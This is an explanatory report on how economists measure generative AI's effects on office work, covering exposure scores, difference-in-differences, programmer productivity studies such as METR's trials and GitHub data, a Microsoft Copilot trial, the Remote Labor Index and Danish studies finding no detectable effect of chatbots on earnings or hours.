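# Measured effects of generative AI on office work, compared with robots in physical work

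## How an effect of AI on jobs is defined and measured

Generative AI is software that learns from large amounts of data to produce text, code, images or actions. It includes chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Generative AI spread through offices within about three years. Robots, which move and handle physical things, have spread through factories and warehouses over decades, and driverless vehicles have begun to carry passengers and freight. Economists who study how these technologies affect employment, hours and pay disagree, partly about the facts and partly because they define "effect" differently.

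Office work, or white-collar work, is work that people do mainly with information and could in principle do on a computer. Manual work, or blue-collar work, requires someone to move, handle or operate things in a physical place. This distinction is useful for classifying tasks but rather poor for classifying people.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

One occupation can include both manual and office work. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists setting up and monitoring ventilators, catheters and central lines among the manual tasks of acute care nurses. The same nurses also do office work when they write up patients' notes, read test results and fill in discharge forms, but national statistics count each nurse once, under one occupation. The name of an activity can also cover different kinds of work. O*NET uses "execute sales or other financial transactions" both for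 casino cashiers, who cash cheques across a counter, and for online merchants, who e-mail confirmations to customers. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) use this pair in *GPTs are GPTs* to show that researchers can learn little from an activity until it is tied to an occupation.

When a machine takes over one task in a job, the effect on the job depends on the tasks that remain. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast telephone operators with academic economists. Automatic switching took over nearly all of the operators' work, and demand for operators fell sharply. A tool that files economists' expense reports would only free time for the rest of their work, so demand for economists might fall a little or even rise.

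Imas and Shukla (2026), in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explain the second case with a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in which a job's output is the quality of its tasks multiplied together. Suppose a worker splits ten hours equally between two tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. Output is 5 × 5 = 25. If a program takes over one task at quality 4, slightly worse than the worker did, the worker can spend all ten hours on the other. Output rises to 4 × 10 = 40, and the worker becomes more valuable. On this reasoning, a management consultant with seven or eight interdependent tasks may be safer than a long-haul truck driver, whose job is mostly driving, even though the consultant's work overlaps far more with what AI can do. This protection could end abruptly, because an employer saves the whole wage only by automating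 the last remaining task, and so gains most from that step.

### Why faster work can cut or raise employment

If each worker produces more, an employer needs fewer workers for the same output. But producing more per worker also lowers costs, which usually lowers prices, and customers may then buy more. The net effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent.

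Suppose an office sells 1,000 market reports a year and each takes ten hours, for a total of 10,000 hours of labour. AI cuts the labour per report by 20%, to eight hours, and the price also falls by 20%. If the price elasticity of demand is constant at 0.5, sales grow to about 1,118 reports (1,000 × 0.8^−0.5). These need about 8,940 hours, so labour used falls by about 11%. If the elasticity is 1.5, sales grow to about 1,398 reports, which need about 11,180 hours, so labour used rises by about 12%. At an elasticity of 1, labour used does not change. A 20% cut in labour per report equals a 25% gain in output per hour, which is within the 15–30% that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for most experiments in real workplaces, so the example is not extreme.

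Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, derives a general rule for how employment changes with output per hour, A. The labour used equals the quantity sold divided by A. In a competitive market with constant wages, the price falls in proportion as A rises. A 1% rise in A then raises sales by ε%, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, and lowers the labour needed per unit by 1%. Employment therefore changes by ε − 1 per cent, growing if ε is above 1 and shrinking if it is below 1.

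The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the office keeps its old price, it still sells 1,000 reports and labour falls by the full 20%. The rule also applies only to technology that makes workers more productive. If a machine does the entire job, extra sales create no extra work for people in that job.

Elasticity changes over time as well, and this is the main point of Bessen's history of American manufacturing:

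| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

When cloth was expensive, many people went without, and each fall in price brought in new buyers and new uses. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so mills hired more workers. Once most households had the cloth they wanted, further gains in output per hour cut jobs. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though trade accounts for part of that loss. It is hard to know in advance how much more legal advice, software or market research people would buy if prices fell, and this probably matters as much for employment as the speed of the AI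 does.

### Exposure scores

Nobody can directly observe which jobs AI is changing, so most studies begin by ranking occupations by exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up or that people already use it for. Eloundou and colleagues built the most widely used score in 2023. Human raters and GPT-4 classified each task by whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time needed without loss of quality. A task counts as 1 if the language model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need additional software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks.

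In a hypothetical occupation of ten equally weighted tasks, a language model could halve the time for three tasks on its own and for four more with added software, but not for the other three. The score is (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 0.5. Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks twice the weight of supplementary ones in their occupation scores. If the three unexposed tasks were core and the other seven supplementary, the score would drop to 5/13, or about 0.38.

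On this measure, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with half or more exposed. These figures are estimates of what was technically feasible in early 2023, not forecasts of job losses, though readers often take them as such. The score is the same whether a tool helps a worker or replaces the worker.

The half weight for tasks that need added software is a convention, and changing it greatly changes how many workers count as exposed. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, recalculated the 2023 scores with other weights. With half weight, 36.2 million American workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. The number falls to 5.5 million with no credit for those tasks and rises to 74.1 million with full credit. No data can settle which weight is right, because the software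 to be credited hasn't been built yet. The scores also depend on the rater. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, cite a replication in which three newer models used the same rubric and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between them. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical tasks, such as the nurse's.

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, published in March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, proposed an alternative measure called observed exposure, which draws on records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. A task counts as covered if it is feasible according to the 2023 scores and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Fully automated tasks get full weight, and tasks in which Claude assists a person get half. An occupation's observed exposure is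 the average across its tasks, weighted by the share of working time each task takes.

Suppose the ten tasks in the earlier example take equal time. Seven are feasible, but only three appear often enough in the records to count. Claude does one of these automatically and helps people with the other two, so observed exposure is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.2, against 0.5 on the older score. Gaps in the real data are about this size or larger. For computer and mathematical occupations, Massenkoff and McCrory put feasible exposure at 94% and Claude's actual coverage at 33%. The 2023 ratings class authorising drug refills as fully exposed, for example, but Claude's records contained no sign of the task. Legal limits, missing software links or the need for a human check can keep a feasible task out of the records.

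Observed exposure also has limitations. A lawyer's use of a specialised legal AI service does not appear in Claude's records, so low coverage can mean either that AI does not help with a task or that people use other AI tools for it. Massenkoff and McCrory built the measure from records from August and November 2025, and use has changed since. The measure also keeps the 2023 ratings as a filter, so a task that the raters judged infeasible scores zero however much people now use AI for it. For this reason, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) rejects such hybrid scores as independent evidence of adoption.

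Claude's users are also unrepresentative of the workforce. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) report that computer and mathematical occupations produced 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but make up 3.4% of American employment, while food preparation workers produced 0.7% of conversations but make up 8.8% of employment. Yin and Ogut rebuilt the hybrid score and used it to estimate the relation between exposure and employment. When they reweighted Claude's users to match the workforce, the estimate shrank by 93% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. When they used data from Microsoft's Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely, the estimate shrank by 42% and remained statistically significant. A result that appears with only one exposure measure is therefore suspect.

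### Comparing two groups over time

An exposure score only sorts occupations. To estimate an effect, researchers usually turn to difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed one:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Here is an invented example with unemployment rates:

| Group | Before AI | After AI | Change |
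| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed occupations | 3.0% | 3.6% | +0.6 points |
| Unexposed occupations | 5.0% | 5.2% | +0.2 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | +0.4 points |

Unemployment is lower in the exposed group in both periods, but this does not affect the estimate, because the method compares changes, not levels. The 0.2-point rise among the unexposed represents the effect of everything that hit both groups, such as a slowing economy. The remaining 0.4 points of the exposed group's rise are the estimated effect of AI.

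The calculation depends on the assumption that, without AI, unemployment would have changed by the same amount in both groups. If higher interest rates had hurt software firms more than restaurants, for example, unemployment in the exposed group might have risen by 0.5 points even without AI. The true effect would then be 0.1 points, and the method would have overstated it fourfold. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* lists over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers as other ways exposed and unexposed occupations differ. It also cites a study in which job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who use ADP payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, likewise report some divergence before ChatGPT and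 describe their findings as descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but nobody can observe what would have happened later without AI.

The method can also miss or underestimate an effect. If AI raised unemployment equally in both groups, the two changes would cancel and the estimate would be zero. If office workers who lost their jobs took manual ones and displaced other workers, unemployment would rise in the comparison group and the estimate would be too small.

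Massenkoff and McCrory applied the method to the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate the American unemployment rate. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no observed exposure, and found that the gap in unemployment had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. By their rough estimate, the comparison could detect a difference of about one percentage point. Unemployment in the exposed group was around 3%, so AI could have raised the number of unemployed there by nearly a third without clearly showing up in the comparison. The survey is also poorly suited to tracking young people who never get a first job, because they have no previous occupation to be classified by.

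### Adoption, intensity of use and effect

Many headline figures about AI at work measure adoption, meaning that a worker or firm has started to use it. Intensity is how much of their work they do with it, and an effect is a change in output, hours, pay or employment that would not have happened without it. Adoption can be widespread even when the effect is small. For example, if 60% of an office's staff use a chatbot on tasks that fill a tenth of their hours, and finish those tasks in 20% less time, the office saves 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.2% of its total hours. A survey would correctly show that most of the staff had adopted AI, but a payroll study would probably detect no effect.

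Saved time is not itself an effect on jobs. The office may produce more, let people go home earlier or leave a vacancy unfilled, and only the last of these reduces employment. Exposure is even less direct evidence of an effect, since it can be high where nobody has adopted AI. Lund and colleagues note that a Danish study of chatbots used the 2023 exposure scores only to choose which occupations to follow. The researchers had to determine separately whether workers in those occupations used chatbots and whether their pay or hours then changed.

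## The output of programmers and other office workers who use AI

Researchers can trace a gain from AI further in programming than in other office work, because programmers leave a dated record of most of what they do. They keep a project's code in a shared store called a repository, often on GitHub. A programmer saves a set of related changes as a commit, then opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to check the changes and merge them into the main version. From time to time, the team packages the result as a release that other people can install. AI can speed up the writing of code a great deal but the later steps much less, so the measured gain depends heavily on which of these units researchers count.

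### Time spent on single tasks

Early studies mostly looked at narrow tasks and found that AI helped. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work*, one of the first studies in a real workplace, found that the gains among customer-support staff went mainly to the less experienced. In early programming trials, developers using AI finished set exercises 21% and 56% faster. One exercise was to write a very basic web server, the sort of code that appears many times in language models' training data.

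*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run in early 2025 by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because they defined the tasks before the flip, writing longer code or splitting work into smaller pull requests could not count as extra output.

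With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They knew the projects well, which averaged over a million lines of code, but fewer than half of the developers had previously used Cursor, the main AI editor in the trial. The models dated from February to June 2025, so the slowdown applies to older tools. The gap between the believed and measured effects is the more lasting result, because many figures on AI at work still come from asking people.

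METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits. METR thinks both estimates probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

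For example, if a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, the true saving is 20%. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

As randomised trials have become harder to run, METR has tried two cheaper methods, which give much larger estimates. For the first, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the work took with AI. For the second, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of the work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.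 Both can be true, since a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken a week, but that the project did not much need. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

Estimates of how long finished code would have taken a person have the same problem. Epoch AI, a research group, had AI models estimate how long 7,524 merged pull requests in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would have taken without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor's output would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours. This didn't necessarily save OpenAI three days' wages, because the company might not have paid that much for the work.

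### Pull requests at one company

Studies based on records of ordinary work avoid the problem of developers who refuse to give up AI, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed case, following 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

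He and colleagues used difference-in-differences to estimate how much of the doubling came from AI, comparing people whose AI use changed with coworkers whose use did not change in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. This combines a jump of about 12% when someone starts using AI with a larger increase that grows with use. The rest of the doubling reached everyone at once in early 2026, whether they used AI or not. Better review software or other AI tools may have caused some of it, so the researchers place the full effect of AI at a factor of between about 1.5 and 2.09.

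The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Two estimators that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI give average gains of roughly 14% and 18%, and the 18% is not statistically distinguishable from zero. According to He and colleagues, these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The heaviest users tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive people use AI more. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which is consistent with the slowdown METR found in mature projects.

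There is little sign of the padding that a target of this kind encourages. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk it. Longer working hours account for at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weak evidence about a slower decline, because a growing volume of new work dilutes the share of reverts and code that is hard to maintain may cause no problems for years.

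The load on each code reviewer doubled, because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests to check but only 1.5 times as many people checking them. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Part of the increase in output therefore depended on the company being willing to ship code that no person had looked at closely. Spending on Anthropic's Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

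Other projects have not cut human review as far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 open-source repositories for AI research and development. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappears when the calculation is weighted by contributor.

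He and colleagues treat the gain at the company they studied as an upper bound on what is typical, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories. They also could not tell what the extra code was worth to customers.

### From code to releases and downloads

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gain further, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each adopter of an AI tool with a developer who was similarly active in the same week one year earlier. A comparison with apparent non-adopters in the same year would have been unreliable because many of them probably used AI without leaving a public trace. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption separately for autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, agents that work under the developer's supervision, and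 agents that carry out a whole task alone.

| Unit of output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Independent agents | All three combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
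| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI tools raised coding activity, measured in commits, by 180% and releases by 30%. Both figures add the effect of autocomplete on developers who subscribed in 2022 to the effect of agents on developers who adopted them in 2025, so the researchers did not observe the full increase in any one group.

The percentages are also averages of individual gains. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their joint output rises by only 11%. The difference matters here because the least active quarter of developers gained most from supervised agents, at 217%, while the most active quarter gained 62%. In an older and far smaller estimate, Daniotti (2025) and three co-authors calculated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and had raised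 programmers' output by 3.6%, with nearly all of the gain among experienced programmers. Both patterns can hold, because experienced programmers are not necessarily the most active and the 2025 estimate mostly predates agents.

People tend to adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, so their output could rise even if the tool had no effect. Demirer and colleagues checked for this bias with two products that contain no AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Even if all of that 23% were bias, most of the gain in commits from AI would remain. The figure for releases is less certain. It is based on the minority of developers who had made releases before, and the gain from supervised agents comes mostly from users of Claude Code (+29%), with almost none among users of GitHub's agent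 or Codex.

An illustration shows how 2.8 times the coding can yield only 1.3 times the releases. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, with 36 spent on coding and 64 on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and publishing. The 36 hours were chosen to make the two measured figures consistent and are not an estimate by Demirer and colleagues. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, it takes about 13 hours and the whole release takes about 77. The same people can then produce 100/77 ≈ 1.30 times as many releases, a rise of 30%. Even if coding took no time, the other 64 hours would remain, and releases could rise by no more than 56%.

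Demirer and colleagues use a more general model, in which each stage combines material from the stage before with new effort. If the supply of material grows by a factor G and the effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

[θ × G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the incoming material, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well extra material can make up for missing effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which make ρ equal to −3. Programmers produced 3.28 times as much code with autocomplete. Applying the formula to that increase stage by stage gives 1.54 times as many files (1.51 measured), 1.30 times as many commits (1.36 measured), 1.19 times as many pull requests (1.11 measured), 1.13 times as many projects (1.14 measured) and 1.09 times as many releases (1.10 measured).

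With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, barely more than the gain from autocomplete. Bigger gains have to come from tools that help at later stages. Agents already do this to some extent by writing up changes and opening pull requests themselves, and they raised the number of pull requests by much more than the formula predicts from their effect on code alone. The model is crude, with the same two numbers at every stage, but it gives a reason to expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI does more of the checking.

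The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions also multiplied, and a long decline in new Android apps stopped. Yet total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time and attention to give to new ones; Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. Their data also leave out software that companies build for internal use, where gains could be large without appearing in download counts.

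### Email, documents and meetings

Few other office jobs leave records as good as a programmer's, so trials of general office work usually measure how people spend their time. The largest such trial in this report comes from *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and video meetings, to a random half of 7,137 workers.

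Workers with a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours on email each week, from a starting point of 11.7 hours, and answered about as many conversations as before. The number of documents they completed did not change, and neither did their time in meetings, even though they used Copilot most in meetings. Dillon and colleagues think this is because workers can change how they handle email on their own, but a shorter meeting needs everyone's agreement, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with a licence.

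Reports of this trial often give a larger saving, 3.6 hours or 31%, for people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. Many licence holders seldom opened it; *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, puts weekly use at 38%. The larger figure is the average saving of 1.29 hours divided by the share of workers who became regular users because of the licence, about 36% (1.29/0.36 ≈ 3.6). This assumes that occasional users saved nothing. If they saved a little, the true figure for regular users is lower.

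For an employer deciding whether to buy licences for everyone, the better guide is 1.3 hours a week, or about 3% of a 40-hour week. This figure measures the reduction in time spent on email, not a gain in output, because the researchers could not see the content of anyone's work. The freed time went into longer stretches without email, which may be valuable. The trial tested the assistants of 2023 and 2024, used by individuals in teams that had not changed how they worked, so it provides little evidence about agents that can complete a whole assignment.

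### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on whole assignments. It uses 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as animation, product design, architecture and data analysis. The median project took its human author 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges compare the two results. The agent succeeds if its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it.

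In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. This figure doesn't show what newer agents can do.

Even a much higher score would not mean that AI could replace the same share of remote workers. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require dealing with people, projects whose results take time to appear, and kinds of programming that are hard to judge on screen. Each project counts equally, whatever its length. A few very long projects raised the average to 28.9 hours, far above the median. If an agent succeeded on 40% of the projects, and these averaged 11.5 hours, they would make up only about 16% of the total hours (0.4 × 11.5/28.9).

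Someone also has to check which results are good. Suppose a client has 100 projects that would each take a person ten hours, gives them all to an agent first, and spends an hour checking each result. At a success rate of 40%, the checks take 100 hours and people spend 600 redoing the failures. The total is 700 hours instead of 1,000, a saving of 30%. At the 2.5% success rate of October 2025, the total would have been 1,075 hours, more than doing everything by hand. In this example the agent saves time only if it succeeds on more than ten projects, and each success beyond the tenth saves ten hours. A real client could do better by giving the agent only the projects that suit it, or by repairing a nearly finished result that the index would count as a failure.

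An employee's job also includes work that isn't assigned as a brief with files attached, such as finding out what a client wants or fixing something that broke months after delivery. If an agent takes over the projects that do come with a brief, the employer may cut the job or take on more clients at a lower price. The index comes closest to measuring lost work for freelancers who sell one finished piece at a time, since a client who accepts the agent's version has no reason to pay for theirs.

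## Earnings and hours of Danish workers after chatbots arrived

Measuring whether time saved with AI changes pay or hours requires data on both who uses AI and what they earn. Researchers can get both in Denmark, where Statistics Denmark can send a survey to every citizen's digital mailbox and link the answers to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation.

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied the earnings and hours of Danish workers in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), using records up to June 2024. In March 2026 they revised the study as *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, with records up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. In both versions they found no detectable effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours.

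### Surveys and comparisons

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations with high exposure to AI: accountants, customer support staff, financial advisers, HR professionals, IT support staff, journalists, legal professionals, marketing professionals, office clerks, software developers and teachers. They invited 115,000 workers in late 2023 and again in late 2024. Each time about 25,000, just over a fifth, gave complete answers. The 2024 respondents came from about 7,000 workplaces. To check whether AI enthusiasts were more likely to answer, which would have been a problem at this response rate, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the prize for taking part from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes attracted more respondents, but the share who used chatbots differed by at most two percentage points across prize levels.

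By late 2024, about 60% of respondents had used a chatbot for work. Users whose employers encouraged it earned about 9% more than similar people who neither used chatbots nor had such an employer, and users without encouragement earned about 4% more. But both groups already had this lead before ChatGPT came out. The difference-in-differences estimate of the effect on earnings is close to zero, as are the separate estimates for hourly wages, hours and the chance of having a job.

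In 2025, Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects on earnings larger than 1%. In the 2026 version of their paper, they raised that limit to 2%. They do not explain the change, but the newer version covers six more months and estimates separate effects for 2023 and 2024. It also compares users only with non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbots, whereas the older version used all non-users. Smaller groups and shorter periods usually widen the margin of error, so the higher limit probably reflects lower precision rather than an emerging effect.

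Even the 2% limit depends on a correction. Users' earnings were already growing slightly faster than non-users' before ChatGPT, so Humlum and Vestergaard subtract a separate trend for users. If chatbots raised pay gradually, the correction would also remove part of that effect. Without the correction, their month-by-month estimates rule out only effects above 3%.

None of the groups most likely to have gained had a detectable change in earnings: daily users, workers who had started using chatbots by late 2023, those who reported saving more than an hour on each day of use, and those who said AI had improved their work or given them new tasks. None of the 11 occupations had a detectable change either, but those estimates are much less precise, and in the 2025 version of the paper they generally ruled out only effects above 6%.

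Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not differ detectably from others in total hours, hiring or departures. For total hours, the estimates again rule out differences larger than 2%. People who already worked at these workplaces before ChatGPT's release, including those who later left, also worked the same hours as their counterparts elsewhere.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell in several of the exposed occupations, much as it had in American payroll data, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard rule out a change of more than a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of employment. That limit is loose relative to the share itself, which was only about 8%. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so the largest decline that fits the data is 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points across all workplaces. The actual decline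 was about 0.6 points, so adoption could still explain nearly a quarter of it.

### How much pay should have changed

Users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours in the 2025 version and 3.0% in the revision. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated these figures from the time people said they saved on a day of use and how often they used a chatbot. Someone who saves 37.5 minutes of an eight-hour day saves 7.8% of their working time if they do so daily, but 1.6% if they do so once a week. Averages by occupation ranged from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals.

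Experiments in some of the same occupations often found productivity gains above 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard explain the gap partly by infrequent use, since the typical user turned to a chatbot only every third or fourth day. The experiments also focused on occupations where chatbots help most, and many workers get less support from their employers than participants in an experiment do.

The effect on pay also depends on pass-through, the share of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay. For the 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether chatbots had changed their earnings, compared the answers with the time workers reported saving, and estimated a pass-through of 3–7%. The table treats the 2.8% time saving as an equal gain in productivity and shows the implied change in pay at several pass-through rates.

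| Pass-through | Calculation | Implied rise in pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3%, low estimate | 2.8% × 0.03 | 0.08% |
| 7%, high estimate | 2.8% × 0.07 | 0.20% |
| 26%, Swedish estimate | 2.8% × 0.26 | 0.73% |
| 100%, full pass-through | 2.8% × 1 | 2.8% |

A pass-through of 3–7% implies a pay rise of about 0.08–0.2%, well below the 2% that the revised study could rule out. Even the Swedish rate, which Balke and Lamadon (2022) estimated for changes in individual workers' productivity, implies a rise too small to detect. The official records exclude only a pass-through above about two-thirds in the revision (2/3.0) or a third in the 2025 version (1/2.8). The 3–7% estimate comes entirely from what workers said about their own time and pay, and Humlum and Vestergaard advise caution about it. The absence of a measurable effect on pay is therefore what one would expect if chatbots saved a little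 time and employers passed on an ordinary share of the gain, and equally if workers had overestimated their savings, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did.

Several factors may explain why little of the productivity gain reached workers' pay. Workers who use a chatbot without their employer's backing are in a weak position to ask for a raise because of it, and an hour saved may be worth little to the employer until someone reorganises the work around it. Some people may also accept unchanged pay because chatbots make their jobs easier or more interesting. As for hours, about 85% of the users who saved time said they spent some of it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took longer breaks or more leisure.

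### New tasks and changes of occupation

About 8% of users reported entirely new tasks because of chatbots when their employer had done nothing to promote the tools. The share was roughly 17% where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them or offered training. Humlum and Vestergaard classified workers' descriptions of the tasks that involved AI. About 42% concerned producing content or ideas, 35% checking AI's output or its proper use, and 26% fitting AI into existing work. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of the technology, mostly in monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

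Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. By December 2024, their hours in their current occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, which indicates that more of them had recently moved into it. The pattern was clearest in IT support and absent among teachers and accountants, whose occupations require years of formal education to enter.

Between November 2022 and December 2024, the earnings of chatbot users who switched occupations grew 12 percentage points more than those of other Danish workers employed in both months, whether or not they switched. Part of this difference came from moving into better-paid occupations. People often change occupation because the new one pays more, so isolating AI's contribution would require comparing these users with people who switched without using chatbots. Switching could also lead to chatbot use,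 since newcomers have more to learn and may find chatbots more useful. There were too few switchers to raise the average earnings of all users.

### What the comparisons could miss

The records end before capable AI agents were in wide use, so the result applies mainly to chatbots that answered questions and drafted text. Time savings have since become large for a minority of workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Most workers (55%) did not use AI regularly, but 9% said it saved them eight or more hours a week, and this group accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Eight hours is 20% of a 40-hour week. If 7% of that saving passed through to pay, pay would rise by 1.4%, an increase that a study as precise as the Danish one could miss.

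Danish collective agreements, which cover 81% of workers, might also hide an effect. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that Danish employers can hire and dismiss people about as cheaply as American ones, and that most workers in the 11 occupations negotiate with their employers every year. They also compare occupations with different pay-bargaining rules. Nearly all software developers under collective agreements negotiate pay at their own firm, while 96% of teachers under such agreements have centrally negotiated pay. If rigid agreements were hiding gains, developers' pay should have risen relative to teachers', but there was no systematic difference. This comparison answers only part of the objection, because the estimates for single occupations are imprecise.

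Comparing chatbot users with non-users cannot detect a change that affects both equally. Humlum and Vestergaard give three reasons to doubt such a change. The 11 occupations kept a stable share, about 20%, of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. In their economic model, adopters affect other workers only if the adopters' own pay or employment changes, so finding no change among adopters implies little effect on anyone else.

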